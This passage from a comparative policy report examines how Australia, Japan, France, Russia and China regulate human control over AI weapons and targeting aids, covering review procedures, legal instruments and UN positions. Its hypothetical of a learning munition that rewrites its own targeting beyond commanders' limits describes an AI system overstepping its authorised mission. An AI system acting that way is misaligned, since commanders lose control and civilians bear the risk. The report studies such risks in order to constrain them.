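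The Cove describes a scenario in which a commander has ninety seconds to decide on a partner's target recommendation and asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australian law and rules of engagement apply whoever wrote the software, which answers part of the question. The commander must judge whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and what precautions are feasible. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, which The Cove treats as common ground among the partners, so an American tool may reflect a somewhat different reading of the law.

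The commander will find it much harder to know what checks the partner has made. If the tool is American and only proposes targets, Directive 3000.09 probably did not apply to it, and perhaps no one had to show that operators could catch its mistakes. If it is British, JSP 936 required a project team to set out who checks what, but the team may have assumed that the user would be a British analyst with more time. In both cases, the partner keeps the evidence unless Australia asked for it in advance.

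The model's confidence score of 0.94 is not enough to decide the matter. Suppose the score meant that 94 in 100 such recommendations were correct, and that all seven targets on the scenario's list had the same score. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong target would be 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35 percent. The actual accuracy may differ from 94 percent, particularly if the developer tested the model on different terrain, and the score may not reflect the danger to people near the target.

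The Australian settings do not mention partners' systems. They cover AI "for use by Defence", which on a natural reading includes a partner's program when an Australian officer acts on its output. On that reading, an Accountable Officer should have documented the risks, settled the control model and arranged training before the deployment. But the settings' examples of Accountable Officers are people responsible for Australian capabilities, so a tool that Australia never bought may have no such officer. The British rules are clearer because they require a senior officer to check that foreign AI meets national policy. Without an equivalent Australian rule, the commander may be the first Australian official to assess the software.

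Adopting one partner's phrase would not solve this, since none of the phrases contains a test. The Cove declines to recommend "meaningful human control" as a separate doctrinal standard and proposes procedures that units could try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each.
- A second officer must agree to riskier strikes, such as those above a set level of expected civilian harm.
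- The legal officer asks five scripted questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- Every strike that relies on an AI recommendation leads to a recorded review.

These procedures would work under any of the allied wordings, and an inspector could check whether a unit had followed them. But they are hard to fit into the scenario, where the legal officer has thirty seconds, or six for each question. Before the mission, staff would have to establish where the data came from and how the partner tested the model, so that only the facts of the particular strike were left to check in the final minute and a half.

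A stricter Australian procedure may let the target escape while the commander checks. The partner may also carry out the strike itself, in which case an Australian refusal keeps Australia out of a doubtful attack but does not protect the people being attacked. Coalitions already handle such differences by letting members decline particular missions, and The Cove reminds its readers that they can refuse.

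The partner may also replace the model after Australia has examined it. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, an Australian assessment could be out of date in weeks. Australia would need partners to notify it of each update and share their test results.

The need will grow as Australia, Britain and the United States build systems together under AUKUS, their security partnership. In May 2026 their defence ministers chose AI-enabled payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles as a first joint technology project, with deliveries expected from 2027, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Army's journal, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic list differing legal requirements, assurance standards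 and divisions of responsibility among the difficulties of such cooperation. A joint project at least gives the three governments a chance to agree on test evidence and notice of updates before the first delivery, a chance that a commander who receives a partner's finished tool does not have.

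## Japan: review at the research and development stage

Under its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), Japan's Ministry of Defense reviews certain AI projects before they begin, whereas Australia's rules may leave a commander to assess a partner's finished tool during an operation. The ministry cancels any reviewed project that would produce a lethal weapon operating completely without human involvement. This rule goes further than the American directive, which prohibits no type of weapon. But the Japanese document is only a guideline, and it covers only equipment that Japan develops itself.

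### From the 2024 policy to the guideline

The ministry adopted its first policy on AI in July 2024. The policy's full text presents AI as a possible answer to new ways of fighting and to a shrinking, ageing population, which requires the Self-Defense Forces (Japan's armed forces) to use their people more efficiently. The ministry's summary of the policy lists seven main areas for AI, including target identification, command and control, and uncrewed vehicles. According to the summary, AI supports human judgment and the ministry will ensure human involvement. This commitment is declaratory because no official has the task of ensuring that involvement. But the policy also promised a guideline for research and development.

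Much of the guideline's content comes from Japan's diplomatic positions. In a working paper for the United Nations in May 2024, Japan promised not to develop or operate weapons whose use international or domestic law forbids. Japan also holds that no country should develop or use lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. The guideline requires project offices to answer questions based on both positions. The second position is easier to drop, because the ministry describes it as current policy and may revise it if international talks produce an approach Japan prefers.

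The defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced the guideline on 6 June 2025. In the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), he said it was meant to manage risk across all the ministry's research and development and to make the rules predictable for companies that want to take part. The ministry expects this predictability to lead to more AI in its equipment.

### Sorting and the two reviews

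The guideline applies to equipment that uses machine learning, from the first concept to the end of development, and mainly to projects that build prototypes. Staff classify each project by whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability in the system the equipment is part of. If it doesn't, the project is low-risk and skips both reviews. The project office instead does its own assessment against the technical criteria, for instance at ordinary progress meetings.

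This test is harder to manipulate than the British rating of residual risk because a project office cannot lower a system's category by promising that the operator will be attentive.

All other projects undergo a *legal and policy review* before they start. The reviewers are a ministry body that makes overall decisions on AI equipment, and they must include legal experts. On the law, they ask whether the concept:

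- includes measures to avoid unnecessary suffering;
- allows attacks on military targets only;
- includes measures to prevent attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians;
- allows for precautions from the choice of target to the attack itself;
- can comply with the rest of international and domestic law.

On policy, the reviewers ask whether humans can intervene with an appropriate level of judgment and whether the weapon will stay within a responsible human chain of command. They also confirm that it is not a lethal weapon that operates completely without human involvement. If they find the project ineligible on any of these grounds, the ministry cancels it. If they find it eligible, it receives the label "high-risk", which means the ministry has allowed it to proceed.

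High-risk projects then face a *technical review* by the ministry's own AI specialists. It takes place at several milestones, such as before the project starts, before design approval, before testing and before operation. There are seven criteria:

1. **Human responsibility.** Operators can intervene and control the system at the right time and to the right degree, and their role is clearly defined.
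2. **Operator understanding.** Operators can learn how the system behaves, and the design guards against relying on it too much.
3. **Fairness.** Bias in the data and the model stays within an acceptable level.
4. **Verifiability.** Investigators can later check the methods, data and algorithms, and a named person answers for them.
5. **Reliability.** Tests use several measures and, where possible, data that resemble real operations.
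6. **Safety.** A mechanism reduces the risk of serious malfunctions.
7. **Legality.** The design allows operators to follow the law and internal rules.

None of these has a numerical threshold. An appendix suggests 14 tools from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, including a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system. It matches the tools to criteria two to six but includes none for the first, the criterion most relevant to human control.

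### An armed vehicle in the procedure

Suppose the army wants an uncrewed vehicle to guard a coastal road on a remote island. Software identifies enemy vehicles in the camera images and aims a mounted gun, and an operator at a command post decides whether to fire. The example is plausible because the ministry's English summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), shows uncrewed ground vehicles destroying enemy uncrewed vehicles as well as carrying supplies and patients.

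A version that only carried supplies would be low-risk. The armed version goes to the legal and policy review because the software's output directs a gun. An unarmed version that sent target locations to an artillery unit would be harder to classify. If "the system" means the vehicle alone, the software's output affects no weapon, and the project office does its own assessment. If it includes the artillery, the project needs both reviews. The second reading makes more sense because a wrong identification could kill people either way, but the guideline does not specify which reading applies.

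For the armed vehicle, the legal reviewers would examine a written concept. They might ask how the software distinguishes an armoured car from a fire engine, and what prevents an attack when residents are on the road. With an operator deciding on each shot, the concept would probably pass the policy test too.

Suppose the project office also wants the vehicle to keep fighting when jamming cuts its link, choosing its own targets until the link returns. A commander would still have picked the road and the hours. The guideline forbids a weapon that lacks appropriate human judgment *and* cannot operate within a responsible chain of command. On a narrow reading, this vehicle might escape the ban because it has a commander. However, the reviewers' checklist requires the concept to secure both judgment and command, so failing on either should be enough to reject it. The checklist is the safer guide,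 but neither the Japanese guideline nor the American directive defines "appropriate".

If the reviewers reject the concept, the project does not begin. The guideline does not prevent the office from submitting a revised version that holds fire when the link fails. That would be a good result, because the review would have changed the weapon's design at almost no cost.

If the concept passes, the technical reviewers would check at the design stage whether the operator has time to judge each target. Before operation, they would check whether tests included, for example, heavy rain and local farm vehicles. The guideline does not specify what happens if the vehicle fails this review. Presumably the project waits until engineers fix the problem, but the guideline expressly provides for cancellation only when a project fails the legal and policy review.

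### A guideline rather than an order

The Japanese original describes the document as a guideline that those who plan and run projects "should" follow, but it lets them design each project flexibly, guided by the document's ideas. A factsheet from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI, 2025) lists it with guidelines on medical data and on AI contracts in farming.

The ministry could have used a ministerial order (*kunrei*), which is more binding than a guideline. Nakatani signed an order on equipment research and development in October 2015, during an earlier term as minister, and the ministry could have added the AI reviews to it. The ministry left the detailed review procedures and the make-up of the review bodies to separate rules, which could be more binding than the guideline. For now, staff have good reason to follow the guideline, because their minister announced it and a ministry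 body can cancel their project, but an office that skipped a review would not violate any order.

As in Britain, suppliers have duties only through their contracts. A call for proposals from the ministry's acquisition agency in August 2026 suggests how this works. The agency wanted a study of AI for the uncrewed aircraft that will fly with Japan's next fighter, with a guide price of about ¥602 million and results due by March 2029. The call cites the guideline and is premised on people exercising appropriate judgment within a responsible chain of command.

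However, the call states this premise in its description of the problem, not in its scoring criteria. Bidders had to show that they could develop software to assess a situation and decide on actions autonomously in air combat, including combat with medium-range missiles. The most important scored item is whether a proposal helps to solve the stated problem, so a good bid should address human judgment, but no points are reserved for it. By contrast, the call requires proof of conformity with a ministerial order on aircraft safety.

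The agency also acknowledges that weather or jamming can delay or cut communications, so the aircraft cannot depend on continuous outside control. It does not say whether an aircraft may fire while cut off, the same problem as with the vehicle on the coastal road. The call is the clearest public sign that the guideline influences actual projects. It does not show that either review has taken place, because it is for a study, not a prototype.

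### The guideline's answers to the seven questions

| Question | Answer in the 2025 guideline |
|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Staff who plan and run research and development projects "should" follow it. Suppliers have duties only through contracts. |
| Which systems are covered? | Mainly prototypes that use machine learning. Only those whose AI affects destructive functions need the two reviews. |
| What must be shown about human control? | First, a concept that allows appropriate human judgment within a chain of command; later, a design that lets operators intervene in time. |
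| Who approves? | A ministry body, whose members the guideline does not name, decides whether a project may start. Internal specialists conduct the technical review. |
| Who may waive or change the rule? | There is no waiver procedure, but offices may apply the guideline flexibly. The ministry can update it at any time. |
| What is recorded and reported? | Methods, data and algorithms, so that others can verify them later. The ministry need not publish the results of reviews. |
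| What follows a breach? | The ministry cancels ineligible projects. There is no penalty for skipping a review. |

### Stopping a project before it costs anything

Japan's review comes before the prototype project, whereas the first American senior review can come after a prototype exists. By then, no company in Japan has hired engineers for the work and no one has promised the weapon to a unit, so rejecting the project wastes little money and embarrasses few people. It is also much easier and cheaper to plan for a second data link or a clearer operator's screen than to add one to a finished vehicle.

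Companies also benefit from an early answer, because a manufacturer that fears cancellation in the fourth year of a project may decline to take part or charge more to cover the risk.

Reviewers at this early stage can assess only what the system is intended to do. They cannot know how often the software will mistake a fire engine for an armoured car, because it has not yet been trained. The technical reviews partly make up for this. But if the army changes the concept halfway through, for instance by adding a new type of target, the guideline does not expressly require lawyers to review the project again. It calls for continued checks of the legal and policy requirements at milestones, but the reviewers at those milestones are mostly engineers.

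The Japan Times raised two other doubts in 2025: ministry officials do the screening, which makes objectivity hard to ensure, and the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much proprietary AI data companies disclose. The first is serious because the ministry's summary shows government staff on both sides of each review, while outside AI experts may only give opinions. American reviewers are also officials, but the directive at least names their posts. The second is easier to solve at this stage than later, because the ministry can make disclosure a condition of the work before it signs a contract, whereas a supplier with a half-finished weapon has much more bargaining power.

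The guideline also came after several projects had started, and the ministry promised only to consider those already under way in June 2025 case by case. The ministry's summary shows four example projects, at least three of which had started by then, including a combat support vessel project due to run until fiscal year 2030.

### Imports and use in the field

An armed drone that Japan bought ready-made from another country would go through neither review. The ministry still promises not to introduce equipment that it could not use lawfully, and as a party to Additional Protocol I, Japan must conduct an Article 36 review of any new weapon it buys. These commitments concern legality, but the separate policy test for human judgment has no procedure for imports, although the ministry could ask a foreign seller most of the same questions before signing a contract.

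The guideline also stops applying when development ends. It recommends that units try out prototypes and take over risk management once the risks are acceptable, but it does not specify who must approve a retrained model, a new type of target or a move from a coastal road to a town. It also gives commanders no guidance on how long an operator needs to check a target.

The ministry has known for some time that it needs rules for using AI. In November 2025 it issued a tender for help designing ministry-wide AI rules, with the work due by 31 March 2026. The consultants were to outline basic principles, prohibited uses, the duties of users and developers, and a process for approving and auditing models. Such a process could also cover imported software and updates. But the specification came from the ministry's cyber division and does not mention the use of force, so the resulting rules may do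 more for network security than for targeting.

The need has grown since then. Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026) reported in August that the government was considering AI for the forces' command and control system for the first time, to help commanders decide faster. The government expected to include the plan in an update of Japan's three main security documents by the end of the year. Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reported a ministry official's warning that Japan's forces would have difficulty working with the US military if they could not keep up with it. At the time, American forces were using AI to select targets in the fighting with Iran. A Japanese officer who has to match that pace will have less time to exercise the judgment the guideline assumes.

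On 27 November 2026 the ministry released a *Defense AI Vision*, which revises the 2024 policy. It contains five principles and states that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility" (The Straits Times, *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*, 2026). The Thai news service RYT9 considers this clearer than the earlier promise of human "involvement" (*กลาโหมญี่ปุ่นเปิดวิสัยทัศน์*). The ministry also repeated that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons (日本時事新聞, *防衛省がAI活用の新指針*, 2026).

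Press accounts of the Vision describe principles and plans but no procedure for approving AI in the field, although "command" is a stronger word than "involvement". They mention no change to the 2025 guideline, which appears to still be in its first version. A statement about what Japan intends to develop also does not cover what it might buy.

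## France: a political commitment in a system of decrees

France rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in a minister's speech in April 2019, whereas Japan does so in a guideline that comes with a review procedure. France has a hierarchy of legal instruments that could turn such a commitment into a rule, and the government has used them to create an ethics committee and an AI agency for defence. But no public decree appears to contain the commitment or the conditions under which French forces may use weapons with some autonomy.

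### Four legal forms and who signs them

A *loi* is a statute that parliament passes and the president promulgates, though the government often writes the first draft. In February 2018 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, presented a military planning bill, the *Projet de loi relatif à la programmation militaire* (Assemblée nationale, 2018), on the prime minister's behalf. It became law that July.

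A *décret* (decree) ranks below a statute. Either the president or the prime minister signs it, usually with the ministers concerned. The president appointed several ministers through the Présidence de la République's *Décret du 8 février 2024 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2024). Two weeks later the prime minister cancelled €10 billion in spending authorisations through the Ministère de l'Économie's *Décret no 2024-124 du 21 février 2024 portant annulation de crédits* (2024). A decree can therefore have large effects without a vote, as long as it complies with the constitution and statutes.

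An *arrêté* is an order that a minister or a lower authority signs. An *instruction ministérielle* tells a ministry's staff how to organise their work or apply the rules, and the minister or a senior official may sign it. French ministers have no general power to make rules for the public, but the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, has accepted since 1936 that they may regulate their own departments. The armed forces minister could therefore order a review of autonomous weapons without the prime minister's signature.

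In the Defence Code, the letter before an article's number shows its rank. "L" marks a statute, "R" a decree that the government submitted to the Conseil d'État for advice, and "D" an ordinary decree. Under article D. 3121-29, for example, the chief of each armed service decides when a weapon enters service, after hearing from the chief of the defence staff.

### The promise of April 2019

Parly's speech *Intelligence artificielle et défense* (2019), given at Saclay near Paris on 5 April, presented the ministry's approach to AI. Its best-known line was that Terminator would not march down the Champs-Élysées on 14 July, the national holiday. The chair of the parliamentary defence committee repeated the line in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020). President Emmanuel Macron had also said he was "categorically opposed" to fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Theatrum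 Belli's *Dissuader demain de l'emploi d'armes nouvelles*.

The promise placed little constraint on the armed forces. At United Nations talks in August 2019, France described a fully autonomous weapon as one that can define or alter its own mission without human approval and use lethal force without human control or supervision, and held that no such weapon existed. Few officers would want one, since it might not carry out their orders. A parliamentary report of July 2020, available on the Assemblée nationale's website, found that fully autonomous lethal weapons were of no operational interest to the forces. The report also predicted that lethal weapons with greater autonomy would appear soon, and those are much harder to regulate.

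### SALA and SALIA

In January 2020 Parly asked the ministry's new ethics committee for advice. The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) divides the weapons in question into two groups:

- A *SALA* (*système d'armes létal autonome*) can change its own operating rules, particularly for attacking targets, beyond the limits set for its use. It can then act on those changes without a commander assessing the situation.
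- A *SALIA* (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*) can identify, classify, intercept or attack targets by itself, but only after a commander has assessed the situation and assigned the task within limits of time and place. It must also have safeguards against malfunction and misuse, and against commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and report on it.

The committee advised France to refuse to use, manufacture or export SALA. It argued that SALA would break the chain of command, offer no assurance of complying with the laws of war, and violate both military ethics and the constitutional principle of the state's free disposal of its armed forces. If the constitutional argument is right, France already has a prohibition that ranks above any statute. But the two constitutional rulings the committee cites for the principle concerned military discipline and soldiers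 holding local office, and no court appears to have applied the principle to a weapon.

The French refusal is narrow. The French committee would class the loitering munition that needed senior review under the American directive as a SALIA, provided that it cannot leave the ten-kilometre square it searches for armoured vehicles, cannot add new types of target, and has the required safeguards. France could therefore field it without breaking the 2019 promise.

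Other French definitions would give a different result. The 2020 report by the deputies Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde defined a SALA as a weapon that can choose and attack a target alone in a changing environment, which would probably include the munition. *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, a report from the business school EGE, defines it as a weapon that selects and attacks targets without "sufficient" human intervention. Without a legal definition, whether a minister has kept the promise could depend on which text one reads.

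A weapon could rewrite its own programming in ways nobody had approved, although the committee notes that some experts consider such a weapon a contradiction in terms, because a person must have programmed it to do so. For example, a munition that keeps learning during its mission might begin to treat supply trucks as armoured vehicles. The committee preferred to postpone such learning until engineers could check the data and the result, but it did not rule out learning in flight and asked the ministry to define the conditions.

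### The conditions for SALIA

The committee made 25 recommendations and grouped its safeguards under five headings: command, risk control, legal compliance, knowledge and trust. The most concrete concern command:

- For every mission, commanders set an objective, limits of time and place, and rules of engagement. The weapon must not be able to depart from these by itself.
- However urgent the situation, the chain of command must explicitly approve any new limits.
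- One SALIA must not give another a mission beyond the original limits without that approval.
- Only the chain of command may change a mission's objectives or cancel it.

If the tanks drive out of the square and jamming cuts the munition's link, the munition may attack a tank that stayed behind but must not follow the others. The committee listed possible controls, including self-destruction when the link fails, a recall command, and orders that need confirmation by two different means. It left the choice to those who design and use each weapon.

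An inspector could check an operation order against these conditions more easily than against "appropriate levels of human judgment". However, they set no maximum area or duration, so an order to search a whole province for a month would still count as limited in time and place. The committee recommended technical and operational validation before a weapon enters service, but did not say who could refuse it.

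It also deliberately left out decision-support software, which it addressed in a later opinion written after the EU AI Act of June 2024. That opinion, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, gives the example of DeMAIA, a system for crews of the Griffon armoured vehicle. The software analyses images from six cameras, detects people or equipment up to three kilometres away and draws a red rectangle around them. When software informs a decision, a human should still decide whether to accept the risk, and an operator may legitimately reject what the system proposes.

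This is useful protection for an officer who doubts a target, but the same opinion allows considerable flexibility. In the committee's view, the human role should depend on the context, and commanders should be able to vary the level of automation, for instance when many missiles arrive at once. The committee recommends studying how people use these systems in real conditions, but it sets no minimum time for a person to examine a target.

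### Which parts have legal form

Parly gave the ethics committee a legal basis on 17 July, less than fifteen weeks after her speech, by signing the Ministère des Armées' *Arrêté portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019). When the committee first met in January 2020, she spoke of "promises kept" (Ministère des Armées, 2020).

Under the arrêté, the minister appoints the members and decides whether to publish their opinions. The committee can take up a subject on its own initiative, but it cannot consider matters directly linked to the conduct of operations. Its advice is not binding. ActuIA reported that the ministry responded to the 2021 opinion by promising to study it and condemning "any desire to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapon systems". That statement repeated the speech's promise in firmer words but had no higher legal status.

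The AI agency, AMIAD (*agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense*), has a stronger basis. Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, announced it in March 2024 in an address to troops at the École Polytechnique, comparing it to the atomic energy commission of 1945 (Lecornu, 2024, *Ordre du jour*). A decree of 23 April set out its missions, and it began work on 1 May. AMIAD's *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024) makes its director the ministry's technical authority on defence AI. The agency can certify AI products, and its legal and ethics unit leads the ministry's discussion of legal and ethical questions. But the instruction does not mention human control of weapons, and it gives the director no express power to stop a weapon from entering service.

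The ministry's AI strategy is an instruction dated 18 January 2024, so in France a strategy can be an order to staff. The ethics committee describes the strategy's aim as speeding up the use of AI and does not mention any rule on human control in it.

France also has internal rules for the Article 36 review, which the committee quotes without naming the document. They require lawyers to review a weapon again during its service life if new technology or doctrine changes its functions enough to cast doubt on the earlier opinion. The British and Australian rules are vaguer about when a review must be repeated. The French wording would probably cover software that adds trucks to a munition's targets, but the review concerns legality and does not test whether an operator can stop an attack.

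The closest thing to a decree on human control is an older and more general set of rules, Articles D. 4122-1 to D. 4122-11 of the Defence Code. They make commanders fully responsible for their orders, forbid unlawful orders and require soldiers to respect the law of armed conflict. A commander who launches a SALIA remains responsible under these rules, but they do not require anyone to show beforehand that the commander could control it.

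| Part of French policy | Where it stands | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Order of 17 July 2019 | Arrêté |
| AI agency | Decree of 23 April 2024 and organisation rules of 4 September 2024 | Décret and instruction |
| AI strategy | Text of 18 January 2024 | Instruction |
| Legal review of weapons | Article 36 and an internal ministry text | Treaty and internal rules |
| Commanders' responsibility for orders | Defence Code, articles D. 4122-1 to D. 4122-11 | Décret |
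| Refusal of SALA | Speech of 2019 and ministry statement of 2021 | No public legal act apparent |
| Conditions for SALIA | Committee opinion of 2021 | Advice |

The committee's work supports the finding about SALA. An annex to the 2021 opinion lists the legal texts the committee considered, from the constitution to decrees on the powers of service chiefs, and identifies none as a rule on autonomous weapons. The committee also wrote of legal refusals that might apply to SALA "in future". A classified instruction could contain such a rule, or the ministry could have adopted one since 2021 without publicizing it.

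A member of parliament asked the government whether it would propose a national law against producing, developing and using autonomous weapons. In its reply, published on the Assemblée nationale's website, the government first described the benefits of military AI, such as less collateral damage, and then discussed treaty negotiations. No such law appears to have followed.

### What a decree would add

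A decree's first advantage would be publication, normally in the *Journal officiel*, the government's official gazette, where soldiers, manufacturers and judges could all consult a fixed definition of SALA. Some ministry instructions, including AMIAD's, are also public, but a ministry can keep an instruction internal far more easily than a decree.

The legal rank of a commitment matters most when a minister changes his or her mind. Theatrum Belli's *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat* recalls that France first bought drones on the understanding that they would stay unarmed, then decided to arm them. The same could happen with SALA. A minister can drop a promise made in a speech by giving another speech or by no longer mentioning it. If the prime minister had put the promise in a decree, the armed forces minister could not override it with an arrêté or an instruction. The government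 would have to publish an amendment signed by the prime minister, which would make a reversal visible but not prevent it.

A decree would also let the Conseil d'État review the commitment. The government can ask for its advice on a draft, and for some decrees it must. After publication, claimants normally have two months to ask the court to annul the decree. They could also challenge a later instruction for contradicting it. Since 2020 the court has accepted challenges to general instructions that have significant effects on people outside the service applying them. A speech is much harder to challenge, because it usually contains no legal decision to annul.

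Court review would be weaker the closer a decision was to the weapon's use. In 2000 the Conseil d'État declined to review the decision to commit French forces in Yugoslavia, because that decision was inseparable from the conduct of international relations. A judge would be very unlikely to stop a particular strike on the ground that the search area was too large. The decision to bring a weapon into service is more administrative, but a claimant would have to learn about it and then get past defence secrecy. Criminal law constrains soldiers more directly, since the special protection that French law gives them in combat does not cover war crimes.

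A decree also could not do everything the committee asked for, because only a statute can make manufacturing SALA a serious criminal offence. The government can refuse export licences for SALA under its existing powers. France used a statute for anti-personnel mines in 1998. For SALIA, a decree could require each service chief to check the committee's conditions before using the power under article D. 3121-29, because that article was itself made by decree.

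There are reasons to be cautious about putting these rules into law. The committee recommended reviewing its opinion periodically as technology changes, and a definition from 2021 may already fit learning systems poorly. In a later opinion, it warned that the long and detailed EU AI Act could hold back European industry until French forces could choose only "the AI of others". France has also preferred a political declaration at the United Nations to a treaty banning these weapons, and a national definition could limit its negotiators. These concerns apply more to a detailed technical code than to a few articles naming who must refuse a SALA and who must approve a SALIA. Clear rules would also help the forces. EGE argues that a robotic system has military value only if France can use it without risking prosecution at the International Criminal Court or a political crisis at home.

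### More AI in 2025 and 2026

Public announcements since the start of 2025 have mostly been about getting AI into service faster. In *L'IA enjeux de défense*, its press kit for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, the Ministère des Armées counted more than 400 uses of AI, from ideas to systems the forces already use. A few weeks earlier, the parliamentary defence committee had questioned AMIAD's director in a hearing open to the press (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). In June 2025 AMIAD signed a research agreement with the aircraft maker Dassault on AI in air combat, and in February 2026 it agreed to set up a joint robotics laboratory with the engineering school ENSTA, according to Theatrum Belli's *Création d'un laboratoire dédié à l'IA et de la robotique* (2026).

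Catherine Vautrin, armed forces minister since October 2025, has also designated defence AI an essential security interest, which makes exceptional purchasing procedures possible (AASSDN's *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*). The designation is meant to give the ministry control over AI from design to deployment, but it does not settle how much control an operator has over a weapon.

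AMIAD's Pendragon project aims to give the Army, by 2027, a force of robots coordinated by a collective AI, according to Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l'ère de l'IA de défense*. If those robots carry weapons, one could pass a target to another outside the area that the commander approved. In 2021, the committee recommended preventing such transfers. The chief of the Army will decide whether the force enters service, and no public rule appears to require him to check that the robots cannot make them.

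## Russia, China and Israel: rules that outsiders cannot read

Any binding rule France has on autonomous weapons is classified, but many of the related decrees and ministerial orders are public. Russia, China and Israel publish much less. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describe a standing order that requires people to identify and approve every target, but they do not appear to have released its text. Russia has named an internal document on AI weapons but apparently has not published it. China has issued diplomatic papers on human control but no public military rule to match them. Most of the evidence on these three states therefore consists of government claims about rules that outsiders cannot read.

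### Russia's 2022 concept

In 2022 Russia's defence ministry adopted a policy document, called a concept, on how the armed forces develop and use AI-enabled weapons. Military AI was already an official priority. According to *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), President Vladimir Putin argued in 2020 that Russia needed military AI to counter American and NATO advantages.

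The concept is known to exist, but little of its content is documented. Russia gave only its title and year in a 2025 submission to the United Nations. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes it as internal guidelines on human accountability but does not quote it.

The concept's legal force must partly be inferred. As a ministry document, it ranks below federal laws and presidential decrees. In Russian practice, a concept usually sets out aims and principles, while soldiers get their specific duties from orders and regulations. Russia told the United Nations that its forces follow "federal and departmental legal instruments" on the law of war, but did not say whether the concept is one of them. Classified orders may well turn it into duties, but if none do, it is an internal statement of policy without binding force.

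The submission is the best public guide to Russia's official thinking on human control, although the concept may differ from it. Russia wrote that a weapon's control system should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to intervene and, if necessary, switch the weapon off. An upper-level control system could be software, in which case a weapon supervised by another machine would still meet the standard.

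Russia also listed eight ways to exercise control. Some, such as limits on target types, area and duration, would restrain a weapon in the field. Others, such as greater reliability and control over production, are closer to quality assurance. Inspecting a drone at the factory makes it less likely to fail but gives a commander no control over what it attacks. Russia did not specify how many of the eight a weapon needs.

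The submission is most precise about responsibility, which it places on the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use. That official should know how the weapon works. An investigator with access to the files could establish who gave the order and what training that official had.

In August 2023, Alexander Osadchuk, a senior defence ministry official, told Russian television that AI would never have the right to use weapons because that decision would always belong to humans, according to TASS, the state news agency. The later submission is less strict. It allows control "by means other than direct control" and argues that AI weapons can make fewer errors than a human operator.

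### Russia's case against international rules

In November 2023, 164 states supported a UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. Russia and four other states voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. Kozyulin (2026), a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, quotes the ministry's explanation that it saw no grounds for a moratorium or for negotiating a binding instrument.

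Russia (2026) gave fuller reasons in a paper for UN consultations in June. It argued that restrictions are premature until states agree on basic terms, and that existing law already limits how armed forces may use AI. It also objected to the Western idea of "responsible" military AI, because nobody has settled who decides whether a state's use is responsible, or by what criteria. This objection is fair, and applies equally to the American word "appropriate".

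But Russia's alternative, under which each state decides for itself what form human control takes, is no easier to check. Russia notes that Article 36 does not oblige states to share the results of their weapons reviews, and wants any exchange of information on military AI to be "exclusively on a voluntary basis". It rejects reliability and traceability as subjective categories, although its own list of control methods begins with reliability.

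Russia defended this position in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. A coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany, had called for treaty negotiations during 2027. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The conference was due to end on the day Euronews published *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026), but it ran until the next morning. It ended after Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate,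 by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open.

The war in Ukraine shows how little human control can achieve by itself. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that cannot be jammed, so the operator can see the target and call off the attack. The Lieber Institute reports that Russian forces have nonetheless used these drones to hunt civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in the war in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than in 2024. Mako concludes that AI-enhanced weapons have so far made compliance with the law worse. Cable-guided drones are weak evidence for that conclusion because a person steers them, but they are better evidence that an operator's control protects civilians only when the operator obeys the law or expects punishment for breaking it.

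### China's narrow definition

China's main statement on military AI is the December 2021 position paper it submitted to the previous CCW review conference. In it, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) called on all countries to keep weapons that use AI under human control, adding that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". Under this wording, countries must maintain human control but need only make an honest attempt to ensure that humans can stop a weapon. The paper also recommends operator training, an accountability system, and regulation tiered by risk.

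The foreign ministry's paper does not bind Chinese officers, because the ministry does not command the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Central Military Commission under Xi Jinping. The paper is addressed to "countries" and assigns no tasks to any Chinese office.

China set out which weapons it would ban eight months later, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). An unacceptable weapon has at least these five characteristics:

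- *Lethality*: it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- *Autonomy*: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
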